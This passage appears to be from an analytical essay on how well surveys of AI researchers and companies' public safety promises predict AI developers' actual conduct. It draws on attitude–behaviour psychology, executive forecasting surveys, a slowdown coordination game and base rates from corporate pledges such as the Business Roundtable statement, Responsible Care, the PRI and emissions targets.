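|---|---|---|---|---|
| General attitude, one specific act (eight studies in Kraus) | 0.13 | 56.5% | 43.5% | 1% |
| Wicker's usual upper limit | 0.30 | 65% | 35% | 5% |
| Kraus's overall average | 0.38 | 69% | 31% | 8% |
| Glasman and Albarracín's average | 0.52 | 76% | 24% | 15% |
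| Intention to act (422 studies) | 0.53 | 76.5% | 23.5% | 15% |
| Attitude to the act itself (the same eight studies in Kraus) | 0.54 | 77% | 23% | 16% |

Prestwich and colleagues point out that 0.53 is a "large" effect by the usual conventions in psychology. An effect of that size is useful for a yes-or-no forecast, but it reduces the typical error in a forecast of an amount by only 15%. A survey with an effect of 0.13 barely helps with either kind of forecast, and no survey helps much if nearly everyone gives the same answer.

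A "no" is often more informative than a "yes". Ajzen and colleagues describe research on condom use, cancer screening and exercise in which people who did not intend to do these things rarely did them, while 26% to 57% of those who intended to do them did not. The pattern applies to acts that people generally approve of, and hiring safety researchers is presumably one. If an executive says that her company has no plans to expand its safety team, a forecaster should give that more weight than a rival company's statement that it will expand its own.

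Intentions also predict behaviour less well as more time passes. In one reanalysis of studies on condom use, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 after a month and 0.12 after a year. A review of a wider range of behaviours found a smaller decline, from 0.65 within a day to 0.40 after a year or more. An answer from the summer of 2024 is therefore a weak basis for a forecast about 2027.

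How well an attitude predicts an act also depends on the act's difficulty and on social pressure. *Which behaviors do attitudes predict?* (Wallace et al., 2005) pooled 797 studies and found a correlation of 0.41 between attitudes and behavior for acts of average difficulty under average social pressure. The correlation was lower for harder acts and for acts that other people were pressing for. Delaying a flagship model is hard, and a company is likely to face pressure over whether to do it.

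### The correspondence test

Ajzen and Fishbein (1977), in *Attitude-Behavior Relations*, explained why some studies found strong relations between attitudes and behaviour and others found none. They described any act by its target, action, context and time. For example, someone might enrol (action) in an evening course (target) at the local college (context) the next time it runs (time). Attitudes predicted behaviour well only when the question and the act had at least the same target and action.

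Two studies from the same period illustrate this. One used people's attitudes to the church to predict behavior such as donations and attendance, and the median correlation was 0.19. The other used people's attitudes to using birth control to predict whether they used it, and the median correlation was 0.68. Religion and contraception differ in many ways, so the comparison isn't conclusive. The eight studies in the table are better evidence, because their researchers varied how well the question matched the act and held everything else constant. The correlation was 0.54 with a good match and 0.13 with a poor one.

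Predicting a company's decision from a survey answer first requires checking who would act, which psychologists didn't need to do because the person answering was always the one acting. *Correspondence* here therefore means how closely a survey question matches the behaviour in actor, action, object (Ajzen and Fishbein's "target") and time. The context that matters most for companies is what their rivals are doing.

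AI Impacts asked researchers how much society should prioritise AI safety research. A forecaster might use their answers to predict that developer X will raise the share of its staff who work on safety next year.

| | Survey question | Forecast | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Society | Developer X | No |
| Action | Prioritise more | Raise a percentage of staff | Loosely |
| Object | AI safety research, including policy research | Employees who work on safety | Partly |
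| Time | None | Next year | No |

The action respondents want can differ from the action being forecast, and the difference is easy to overlook. Suppose developer X has 1,000 staff, of whom 50 work on safety. It hires 30 more safety researchers but also doubles its total staff to 2,000, so the safety share falls from 5% to 4%. Respondents who wanted more safety research got it, but a forecast that the safety share would rise was wrong.

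By this test, the 2023 finding that 70% of respondents wanted more safety research should predict companies' decisions no better than the 0.13 correlation in the table. It probably predicts them less well, because in Kraus's eight studies the same people answered and acted, whereas here companies make the decisions.

A broad question can predict a broad pattern of behaviour better than it predicts a single act. In a 1974 study, Fishbein and Ajzen asked people about 100 religious behaviours and their attitudes to religion. The attitudes predicted most single behaviours poorly, but their correlations with the total across all 100 were between 0.61 and 0.71. One person expresses a favourable view of the church by giving money and another by organising a picnic, and the total counts both. Similarly, the AI Impacts result may be some guide to how much safety research the conference authors themselves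 will do over several years, counting papers, workshops and students. That is a reasonable use for the result, but it is different from predicting a company's decision.

A question that matched the forecast about developer X would go to someone who approves its hiring budget, and might read:

> On 31 December 2026, what percentage of developer X's employees had safety research as their main job? What percentage do you expect on 31 December 2027? How likely is it, from 0% to 100%, that the percentage will be higher on the second date than on the first?

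The survey would have to define safety research the same way as whoever later counts the staff. The question doesn't ask what *should* happen, because a budget holder may think the share of staff doing safety research ought to rise but know that it won't. Asking for a probability also lets forecasters check the respondents' accuracy over many answers.

### When executives forecast their own company

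Economists have been asking businesses questions like this since the 1940s, and the answers are useful. In a quarterly Duke University survey, chief financial officers of American companies forecast the percentage change in their own company's earnings, capital spending and number of employees over the next 12 months. *Expectations and Investment* (Gennaioli, Ma and Shleifer, 2016) compared the answers with what companies then spent.

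When finance chiefs as a group expected earnings to grow by one percentage point more, they planned to increase investment by about 0.6 points more. A rise of one standard deviation in expected earnings growth went with a rise of 0.8 standard deviations in planned investment growth. The expectations and plans come from the same executives, so this mainly shows that their answers are consistent with each other. The plans were also "highly correlated" with actual capital spending over the period they covered, which is more important for a forecaster.

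What individual companies do can still differ greatly from what they planned. Gennaioli and colleagues matched finance chiefs' answers to particular companies in 1,133 observations from 2005 to 2012. The standard deviation of planned growth in capital spending was 23 percentage points, while that of actual annual growth was 53. The finance chiefs also made predictable errors when forecasting earnings, apparently because they expected recent trends to continue.

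The Bank of England's Decision Maker Panel, which it runs with the University of Nottingham and King's College London, is a similar but larger survey. About 2,500 British businesses, which together account for around 4% of UK employment, respond each month. Respondents are mainly finance directors and chief executives, according to Menzies (2025). *The Decision Maker Panel* (2025), a guide to the survey, explains that respondents describe five scenarios for their own company's growth over the next year and give each a probability, and that the survey team uses these answers to calculate an average expectation.

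A year later, the team can compare companies' expectations with their results. Decision Maker Panel (2025) slides describe the two as "closely correlated" for sales, prices, employment and investment. The charts behind this claim plot averages for 100 groups of responses, and averaging cancels out many of the individual errors. The charts are good evidence that companies expecting to hire more do hire more on average, but the match between expectations and results is likely to be looser for a single developer.

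These surveys differ from the surveys of AI researchers in that their respondents help make the decisions and describe a specific quantity at their own company over a set period. The response rate can't explain why these surveys work, because it is just over 20% for the British panel, not much higher than the 15% to 17% for the AI researchers.

A version for frontier developers would lose an important advantage of the British panel, its confidentiality. The panel publishes only aggregates, which easily conceal individual answers when thousands of companies take part. With nine developers, readers could probably guess who had said what, and executives would answer with that in mind.

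### Answers that make the respondent look good

*Social desirability bias* is the tendency to give answers that make the respondent look good. An executive gains some credit for saying that safety deserves more weight, while a finance chief gains little by telling the Bank of England that capital spending will rise by 5%.

Suppose 60 of 100 executives really want safety to get more weight, and half of the other 40 say they do because it sounds responsible. The survey then reports 80%, and a quarter of those who said yes didn't mean it. If all companies exaggerated equally, their ranking would stay the same. But the companies with the least interest in safety have the most reason to exaggerate, so their answers could easily look like everyone else's.

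Psychologists suspected early on that this bias explained why attitudes predicted behaviour so poorly. They tried disguising the purpose of their questions and measuring heart rate and sweating. Few studies checked whether these methods predicted behaviour better, but those that did found that plain questions predicted it best. So dishonest answers are probably not the main reason for the weak correlations, at least among the students and members of the public who took part. This may not be true of executives, who have more at stake and, in many cases, have staff who help them decide what to say.

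Answers also predict actions better when both are private or both are public. In Glasman and Albarracín's analysis, the correlation was 0.54 when people answered and acted under the same conditions, and 0.37 when one was private and the other public. A statement to journalists may therefore be a better guide to a company's public conduct, such as publishing a test report, than to private decisions, such as how it divides its computing power.

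Alex Bores, a New York legislator and critic of the industry, says that technology companies have a long history of "messaging one thing" and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that he cited as an example OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. A company can want more safety and dislike a particular bill, so this lobbying doesn't prove insincerity. But it suggests checking a company's lobbying record before relying on its executives' survey answers.

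### Respondents who do not decide

LaPiere's study has a flaw that matters a great deal for surveys of companies. The psychologist Dillehay pointed out in 1973 that the person who answered the letter may not have been the person who had met the couple at the door. LaPiere was in effect surveying businesses, so he may have compared an owner's policy with a desk clerk's behaviour.

A more recent study by Howerton, Meltzer and Olson found a similar pattern at bed and breakfasts. The bed and breakfasts more often refused or ignored emailed requests to book a honeymoon when the requests seemed to come from a man with a male partner. When the researchers phoned a different set of bed and breakfasts, every one accepted, whatever the caller's apparent sexual orientation. Refusing someone is probably easier by email than in conversation, but different people may also have handled the emails and the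 calls.

It is possible to estimate how much this weakens a forecast. Suppose that, across companies, staff opinion has a correlation of 0.5 with the opinions of those who decide, and that the deciders' opinions have a correlation of 0.54 with what the company does. If staff opinion is related to the company's conduct only through the deciders, its correlation with that conduct is

0.5 × 0.54 = 0.27.

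The predictor has gone from good to weak, even though every respondent was honest and the question was well matched. The 0.5 is only a guess. It would be higher at a small company whose founders still work alongside the researchers, and it might be close to zero for conference authors, most of whom work elsewhere.

### Wanting to slow down if others do

Even an honest answer from the right person may express a *conditional preference*, which is a wish to act only if others do the same. Many people at AI companies seem to want to slow down only if others do too.

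Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". The petition urges the US government to back an international framework that could slow AI development. The signatories say that no company can slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". In June 2026 Anthropic itself called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Governments can reason the same way. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

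In this example, two companies, A and B, each decide whether to slow down or race ahead. Higher numbers mean that a company values an outcome more, with 4 the best.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

Both companies sincerely want to slow down, because each prefers slowing together to any other outcome. Slowing alone is the worst outcome for each, because its rival would pull ahead and the world would be little safer.

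Let *p* be the probability that A assigns to B slowing down. A's expected payoff is 4*p* if it slows and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, if it races, so slowing is better only if *p* is above two-thirds. If each company thinks there is an even chance that the other will slow, each expects 2 from slowing and 2.5 from racing, so both race. Each then gets 2 when it could have had 4, even though a survey that found 100% support for slowing down would have been accurate.

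Slowing down is harder to justify when a company has more rivals. Suppose it has eight rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of slowing down, and slowing is worthwhile only if all of them do. The chance that all eight slow down is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, well below two-thirds.

Axios calls the companies' situation a prisoner's dilemma, which would make a joint slowdown harder to sustain than it is with the numbers in the table. If each 3 were a 5, a company would most like to race while its rival slows, and racing would be better for it whatever the rival did. Each company would still prefer both slowing to both racing, so each could honestly sign a petition for a joint slowdown, but neither would keep to it without enforcement. With the original numbers, good evidence that its rival had slowed would be enough for a company to slow too.

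Survey researchers can help tell these two situations apart by asking executives, "If you were certain that your main rivals had paused training for six months, would your company pause too?" They could also ask how likely the executives think such a pause is. The AI Impacts question about the pace of progress measured only what respondents would want if its condition were met, but a forecaster also needs to know whether it will be met.

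Companies do sometimes slow down alone. OpenAI paused for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in without an agreement with anyone else. A short pause sets a company back less than a long one, and the break-in had presumably made carrying on look more dangerous to OpenAI. In the table's terms, the incident raised the value of slowing alone. Conditional preferences are therefore a much stronger reason to doubt forecasts of long voluntary slowdowns than forecasts of brief ones after an accident.

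### How staff opinion could still matter

A serious objection is that all this underrates surveys of staff. Frontier developers compete for a small number of skilled researchers. If those researchers care about safety, a company that neglects it may struggle to hire and keep them, and may face constant arguments with those who stay. Staff opinion would then affect decisions even if staff had no formal power.

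Some evidence from psychology supports this, because people with a personal stake in an issue are more likely to act on their opinions. In a study by Sivacek and Crano, students could sign a petition against a proposed graduation exam or volunteer to campaign against it. The correlations between attitude and single actions ranged from 0.24 to 0.42 among students whom the exam would affect least, and from 0.60 to 0.74 among those whom it would affect most. Employees of a frontier developer have a larger stake in its decisions than most conference authors do, so their answers should better predict their own conduct.

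Some of them have acted. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving rather than contribute to a race between Anthropic and OpenAI, and that neither company was "acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly supported him but stayed. Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. A senior employee who says this in public probably says it in meetings too, and his managers can't easily ignore him.

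Resignations can also weaken the pressure they are meant to create. Suppose 70 of a company's 100 researchers want it to give safety more priority, and 20 of those 70 leave. Only 50 of the remaining 80, or 62.5%, want the change, and the people who left were probably the most determined. If the company replaces them with people who are less concerned about safety, the share falls further. Management may make concessions to stop more people from leaving, but if it doesn't, it will have a staff that objects less to its decisions.

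Companies also influence their staff. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company had helped to shape the wording of the petition "Pacing the Frontier". That makes the petition better evidence of what OpenAI is willing to say in public, but weaker evidence that its employees are pressing it to do something it doesn't want to do.

Timing is one way to test whether staff opinion affects a company's conduct. If it does, opinion should change before conduct, and the companies where opinion changed most should later change their conduct most. An event that alarms everyone at once would spoil this test. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training, so even if staff concern also rose that summer, the break-in alone could explain the pause.

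The evidence would be more direct if job candidates turned down offers over safety and the company then changed the policies they had objected to, or if internal documents showed managers giving staff retention as a reason for a decision. As with petitions, a fair count would have to include cases where such pressure failed, such as OpenAI's dispute with the three safety researchers it fired.

The best test for a forecaster would be to survey both staff and budget holders at several developers shortly before the annual budget, then check a year later whether adding the staff answers improved on forecasts made from the budget holders' plans alone. If it didn't, a forecaster who had those plans could ignore the staff survey. Staff pressure might still affect the budget, but the budget holders would already have allowed for it in their plans.

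## Setting expectations from research on corporate promises

Few surveys ask the people who control a company's budget how they plan to spend it. Without such answers, a forecaster can start from what companies in other industries did after making public promises. A public promise binds a company more than an anonymous survey answer does, so survey answers probably predict conduct less well than promises do.

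Some researchers count how often companies did what they had promised, while others compare companies that made a promise with similar companies that didn't. Suppose 80% of the companies that promise to cut pollution go on to cut it, but so do 80% of the companies that promised nothing, perhaps because newer equipment is cleaner. A forecaster should then give each company an 80% chance of cutting pollution, whether or not it made a promise.

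### Decoupling

In 1977 the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal policies because outsiders expect them to, whether or not the policies help with the work. Following all of these policies closely could interfere with the work, so organisations keep them on paper and carry on much as before. Meyer and Rowan called this *decoupling*. They thought it lasted because organisations avoid close inspection and outsiders tend to trust them.

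Bromley and Powell (2012) argued in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* that failing to carry out a policy is only part of the problem, because a company can also carry one out faithfully and achieve nothing. Haack and Schoeneborn (2014), in *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?*, call the first failure "policy–practice decoupling" and the second "means–ends decoupling". For example, a factory might announce safety training and never hold it. Another might train everyone and have as many accidents as before because the training covers the wrong hazards. Attendance records would show that the first factory held no training, but it would take accident figures to show that the second's training didn't work.

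A gap between policy and practice isn't always deliberate. Crilly, Zollo and Hansen (2012), in *Faking It or Muddling Through?*, studied 17 multinational companies through 359 interviews with people inside and outside them. Companies under identical pressure departed from their stated policies in different ways and for different reasons. Where local managers responded without coordination from headquarters, some of the gaps were intentional and others emerged unintentionally. A forecaster doesn't need to determine whether a gap was intentional, but a company may break a promise its managers mean to keep.

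### A statement of values

In August 2019, 181 chief executives signed a statement from the Business Roundtable, an association of the heads of large American companies. The Roundtable had held since 1997 that companies exist mainly to serve their shareholders. The signatories committed to delivering value to all their "stakeholders", who also include workers, customers and local communities. According to Fortune (2021), Reuters called the statement "a bombshell", while Luca Enriques, a law professor at Oxford, thought the commitment "too generic to actually benefit stakeholders".

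Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 of the signatories with 3,961 other listed companies. They weighted the other companies to resemble the signatories, as a group, in size, profitability, growth and other financial measures. They looked up each company's penalties for breaking federal law in 2018, before the statement, and in 2020, after it.

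Signatories were 21.2 percentage points more likely than their peers to have at least one violation in a given year. Since 54.3% of the weighted sample had a violation, this implies rates of roughly 65% for signatories and 44% for peers. The gap was 14.3 points for labour violations and 10.8 for environmental ones. It did not narrow significantly after the signing, and comparing 2017–18 with 2020–21 gave the same result.

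Inspectors may visit famous companies more often, which could explain part of the gap between signatories and peers. This is less likely to explain why signatories didn't improve, because a company that attracted inspectors in 2018 probably still did in 2020.

Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, searched for signs of the commitment in more than 600 documents from 128 signatories. Almost 100 of these companies updated their governance guidelines in the two years after the statement, but almost none changed the wording about the company's purpose. Shareholders at 26 companies submitted proposals about carrying out the statement. All 26 companies opposed them, and most replied that signing had not required them to change how they treated stakeholders. The study has no comparison group, but companies that told shareholders to expect no change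 had more or less predicted that signing would not affect what they did.

Raghunandan and Rajgopal also cite earlier work by Bebchuk and Tallarita, which found that almost none of the chief executives had asked their boards for approval before signing. Many of them may therefore have been expressing their own attitudes rather than their companies' commitments.

Some evidence favors the signatories. *CEOs’ Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* reports that they were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. They also had higher environmental, social and governance (ESG) scores from rating agencies, both when they signed and later. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found higher scores too, but they cite research showing that these scores reflect how much a company discloses, not how well it obeys the law. Leaving Russia is better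 evidence because it was costly and visible. But the difference was slight, and it involved a single decision on a subject far from the statement's main themes. The violations count for more because they directly concern the workers and environment that the signatories had promised to look after.

### An industry's own rules

The American chemical industry's trade association asked more of its members. It set up a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989, after a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the industry's reputation. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes called for "ongoing reduction" of waste but let each company decide how much. Members assessed their own progress, an approach one of the association's board members described as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".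 The association had not expelled anyone for falling short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme with the pollution figures that factories report to the US government. They weighted each factory's releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared the total with what they would expect from a factory of the same size and industry. Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members. From 1990 to 1996, members improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates more slowly.

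Over the study period, the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly 50%, but the pace of improvement increased after 1990 only among companies that had not joined the programme. Someone who looked only at the industry-wide total would have missed this difference and concluded that the industry had kept its promise to pollute less. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the non-members.

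Companies choose whether to join, which makes the programme's effect hard to isolate. A company might join because it finds pollution difficult to cut and wants help, and its slow progress would then make the programme look less effective than it was. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger used conditions at a company's other plants to separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for Dow, but that pressure doesn't directly affect a Dow plant in Louisiana.

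In an early version of their analysis, which covered 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001, they found that membership did not reduce pollution per employee. In the final version, which covered 3,278 plants, they estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%.

Before adjustment, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year between 1990 and 2000, compared with 2.6% for non-members. A forecaster who knew only that a company was a member could have predicted a faster decline, but would have had no reason to expect more improvement from membership after accounting for the company's size, sector and past pollution.

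Critics blamed the lack of outside checks, and the association responded with changes. Its spokesman told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a "modernized management system" and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005 every member also needed certification from an outside auditor.

Third-party certification doesn't seem to have reduced pollution or accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* covers 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and reports no detectable average effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect at 1,136 facilities over the same years.

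The American Chemistry Council now publishes more encouraging numbers. Its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) lists a 6% reduction in hazardous air pollutants and a 14% reduction in greenhouse gas intensity since 2017. Without figures for similar companies outside the programme, these reductions are weak evidence of its effect, as was the 50% fall in the 1990s.

### Investors who promised to invest responsibly

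A company can also benefit from a promise it doesn't keep. The Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI), launched in 2006 with support from the United Nations, commit investors to considering ESG issues when they choose what to buy. By the end of 2021 almost 4,000 institutions, managing more than $120 trillion, had signed.

Kim and Yoon (2021), in *Analyzing Active Managers’ Commitment to ESG*, followed 448 actively managed US funds for about six quarters before and after their managers signed the UN's Principles for Responsible Investment (PRI). After signing, the funds took in 4.9% more new money per quarter. Over six quarters, that would make a fund about a third larger than it would otherwise have been (1.049⁶ ≈ 1.33). But the average ESG score of the shares the funds held did not improve under any of three agencies' ratings, nor did it improve relative to similar funds that hadn't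 signed. The PRI expelled no signatories in those years.

Kim and Yoon could not observe fund managers privately pressing companies to behave better, so they may have missed some real effort. The one exception they found was funds that pick shares by computer model, which made small improvements, perhaps because adding an ESG score to a formula is easy.

Signatories outside the United States did better. *Do Responsible Investors Invest Responsibly?* (Gibson Brandon, Glossner and colleagues, 2022) compared institutional investors around the world. Non-US signatories' portfolios scored about 13% of a standard deviation higher than those of non-signatories, and they improved by about 14% after signing. These differences are small. If scores follow a bell curve, an average signatory would rank at about the 55th percentile of non-signatories. With equal numbers of signatories and non-signatories,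 the correlation would be about 0.06, weaker than the 0.13 that psychologists found between general attitudes and specific acts.

In the United States, signing made no difference to a portfolio's score, even among signatories that reported applying ESG criteria to all their shares. Signatories that reported not using ESG criteria scored 26% of a standard deviation below non-signatories, so reporting no use predicted a portfolio's score better than signing did.

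Gibson Brandon and colleagues offer several explanations for the difference between countries. American signatories attracted extra money after joining, while signatories elsewhere did not, so Americans had a reason to sign without meaning it. American investors were also unsure whether the law allowed them to consider ESG issues when managing other people's money. In Britain, the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, confirmed in 2013 that investors could do so, and British signatories' scores then rose relative to those of British non-signatories. That was one event in one country, but it suggests that some investors had meant what they signed and were waiting for the law to be clarified.

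### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

None of these promises included both a number and a date, but corporate emissions targets do. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed a climate target in 2025.

The best count of how corporate emissions targets turn out is in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025). It covers 1,041 companies with a 2020 target that ran for more than three years and applied to most of the company's direct emissions or most of those from the energy it bought. The average target was a cut of about 24%. Of these companies, 633 (60.8%) reported meeting their target, 88 (8.5%) missed it, and 320 (30.7%) stopped reporting on it without disclosing the outcome.

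Finnair was among the companies whose targets disappeared. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), when 2020 came, the airline's financial statements did not mention its target for that year. It had set new targets for 2025 and 2045 instead.

The missing targets make a large difference to the base rate. Among the 721 companies that reported an outcome, 88% succeeded, so an observer who relied on published results would be far too optimistic. On the other hand, some companies dropped targets that they would have met. Jiang and colleagues could check this for companies with targets for total emissions, and 63.2% of those that had gone quiet would have missed. If the same holds for all 320, about 118 of them would have met their targets, which gives

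(633 + 118) / 1,041 ≈ 72%.

About 61% of the companies met their target and reported it, while perhaps 72% cut their emissions by as much as they had promised.

Even the 61% may be slightly too high. The companies reported their own progress, and Jiang and colleagues counted a company with several targets as a success if it met one and didn't openly miss another, even if others had disappeared. They also left out companies that stopped reporting to the database altogether. The pandemic may also have helped some companies meet their targets, since idle offices and factories emit less. But it does not explain most of the disappearances, because only 15% of the companies that stopped reporting on their targets did so in 2020.

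The figures don't show that targets *caused* companies to cut emissions. Jiang and colleagues did not compare these companies' cuts with those of similar ones that had no target, and companies probably choose targets they expect to hit. The 61% is still useful to a forecaster who wants to know whether a company will keep its promises.

Companies that missed their targets faced almost no consequences. Only three of the 88 failures made the news, and all three companies had admitted failure in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues found that missing a target had no significant effect on share prices, press sentiment or ESG scores, although announcing one had brought better press and better scores. Shares in FedEx and Kraft Heinz, whose failures made headlines, fell by about 4% and 6% relative to the market over the following days. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that admitting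 a missed target can do a company more harm than keeping quiet about it.

### When companies kept their word

Specific promises seem more reliable than vague ones, though the evidence is indirect. Most companies met their emissions targets, while the Roundtable's signatories showed no improvement. Companies set their own targets and could have chosen easy ones, but Jiang and colleagues found no sign that more ambitious targets failed more often. Outsiders can also see when a company has broken a specific promise, which gives managers a reason to keep it or to stop mentioning it.

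The effect of outside monitoring depends on who is watching and what they can do. Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, some of which had committed to finding and correcting their own violations. Those that had committed were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat from a regulator. Sites with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through.

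That seems to conflict with the failure of outside certification in the chemical industry. One likely reason for the difference is that a regulator can fine a company, while an auditor can only withhold a certificate. Auditors may also have checked whether a company had the right management system. A company could have one without polluting any less, which would be means–ends decoupling.

Disclosure rules don't guarantee good results either. In countries that require environmental reporting, about 57% of companies met their emissions targets, compared with 71% elsewhere. Most of the difference comes from targets that disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it, although companies elsewhere may also be exaggerating their success. Reporting rules would probably work better if they required companies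 to account for every target they announce.

Detailed reports can still help people tell signatories apart, because they contain more than the fact that an investor has signed. *Catering through transparency* (Ceccarelli, Glossner and Homanen, 2022) found that the annual reports investors file with the PRI help clients direct their money to the institutions that do more.

Cost also matters. About 70% of companies in low-emission industries met their targets, compared with 56% in high-emission industries, where cuts are usually harder. Wickert, Scherer and Spence (2016) use cost to explain why large companies tend to talk about social responsibility more than they practise it, while small ones do the reverse. A large company already has a communications department, so another announcement costs it little, but changing how dozens of sites and thousands of employees work is expensive. A small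 company can change its practices after a few conversations but may have nobody to write a report about it. This argument is theoretical, but it fits the Roundtable's signatories, which were among the largest companies in their industries.

It is less clear whether early signatories are more reliable than late ones. American investors who joined the PRI late were more likely to do nothing, and companies that set emissions targets in later years tended to have worse environmental records. At the Roundtable, however, the original signatories had more violations than their peers. The 59 companies that signed later were no different from other companies, although that group is too small to settle much.

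### Can talk lead to action later?

Christensen, Morsing and Thyssen (2013) argue that not every gap between words and deeds is hypocrisy. In their view, organisations partly work out what they value by talking about it. When a company's "aspirational talk" exceeds its practice, employees and critics can hold managers to it, and the talk may in time change what the company does. If the public punished every such gap, companies would promise only what they were already doing.

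The argument is hard to test because it includes no deadline. Raghunandan and Rajgopal acknowledge that the Roundtable's signatories might still improve later. Two years is not long for a large company to change, and Kim and Yoon's window of six quarters is even shorter.

Responsible Care provides a longer test. Critics compared the chemical industry's promises with its record, and the association tightened its rules, as Christensen and colleagues would predict. The PRI also introduced minimum requirements in 2018 and expelled signatories for the first time in September 2020, a few months after the press covered Kim and Yoon's findings. In both cases talk led to stricter rules, but 21 years after Responsible Care began, researchers still found no effect of its stricter rules on emissions or accidents.

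The best evidence in favour of aspirational talk comes from the investors outside the United States, whose portfolios improved slightly after they signed. In Britain, however, the improvement followed a change in the legal position. Critics also need to notice when a company falls short, and the press noticed only three of the 88 companies that missed their emissions targets.

Corporate promises may well help over a decade or more, particularly where the law changes in the same direction, but they are very weak evidence of what a company will do next year.

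### Base rates, and how well they transfer to AI companies

| Promise | Evidence | What happened | Starting point for a forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of values (Business Roundtable) | 141 signatories and 3,961 weighted peers | More violations than peers, and no improvement after signing | Same as without the promise |
| Industry code without outside checks (Responsible Care, to 2001) | Up to 3,278 plants, members and non-members | No faster improvement after adjustment, and possibly slower | Same as without the promise |
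| Industry code with outside certification (Responsible Care, from 2005) | 821 plants for emissions, 1,136 facilities for accidents | No detectable effect | Same as without the promise |
| Investment principles, US signatories | 448 funds before and after signing, and similar funds | More money, no better ESG scores | Same as without the promise |
| Investment principles, other signatories | Institutional investors inside and outside the PRI | Scores 13% of a standard deviation higher | Very slightly higher |
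| Emissions target with a number and a date | 1,041 companies, no comparison group | 61% met, 8.5% missed, 31% dropped | About 60% kept and reported |

The Roundtable result probably applies best to surveys and joint statements about AI safety. A survey majority that wants safety given higher priority resembles the Roundtable's commitment to all stakeholders, because neither specifies an amount, a deadline or who has to give something up. AI developers are younger and growing faster than most of the Roundtable's members, so their conduct may change more in two years, but nothing in the study suggests that a vague statement would help a forecaster predict the direction of that change.

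The emissions targets are the closest match to a developer's promise to do something countable by a set date, but the 60% rate needs adjusting for how much the promise costs to keep. Publishing a document costs little, so 70%, the rate in low-emission industries, seems a reasonable start. Holding back a finished model while rivals release theirs could cost a great deal, so even the 56% rate from high-emission industries may be too high. These adjustments are judgements, since nobody has compared the cost of an emissions cut with that of a delay.

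A fast-growing company can hire more safety staff while their share of its workforce falls, as developer X did. A forecaster should therefore rate a growing company's chance of keeping its promise above the base rate if it promised a number of safety staff, and below the base rate if it promised a share.

AI developers attract far more press attention than a typical company with an emissions target, so a broken promise is more likely to make the news. Companies with more media coverage of their emissions were more likely to meet their targets, which is a reason to expect AI developers to keep their promises slightly more often than the base rate. But outsiders can measure a factory's pollution more easily than they can see how a developer divides its computing power, so reporters are less likely to find out when a developer breaks a promise about computing power.

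Responsible Care is a useful comparison for any safety code that AI developers write for themselves. Like chemical companies, AI developers share a reputation, since an accident at one could bring regulation on all of them. A handful of developers can also watch one another more easily than the chemical association's 180 or so members could. But each developer has more to gain from breaking the code, because a few months' lead may be worth more in AI than in industrial chemicals. If the code has no penalties, it is still sensible to start by assuming that it will make no difference.

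The PRI studies apply where a reputation for safety brings in customers, investors or recruits. A developer might then benefit from the reputation whether or not it did the work, as American funds did. The British result and Short and Toffel's findings suggest giving more weight to promises that a regulator can enforce. The promises in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements, should therefore be more reliable than similar voluntary promises.

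The voluntary commitments that AI companies made at the White House are a closer comparison than any of these, but they involve few companies. If nine developers each had an independent 61% chance of keeping a promise, three to eight of them would keep it about 97% of the time. Developers also copy one another, which makes the likely range wider. Unless nearly all of them keep a promise or nearly all break it, the result will be a weak reason to abandon a base rate drawn from more than a thousand companies.

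## Checking the answers against safety staffing and team closures

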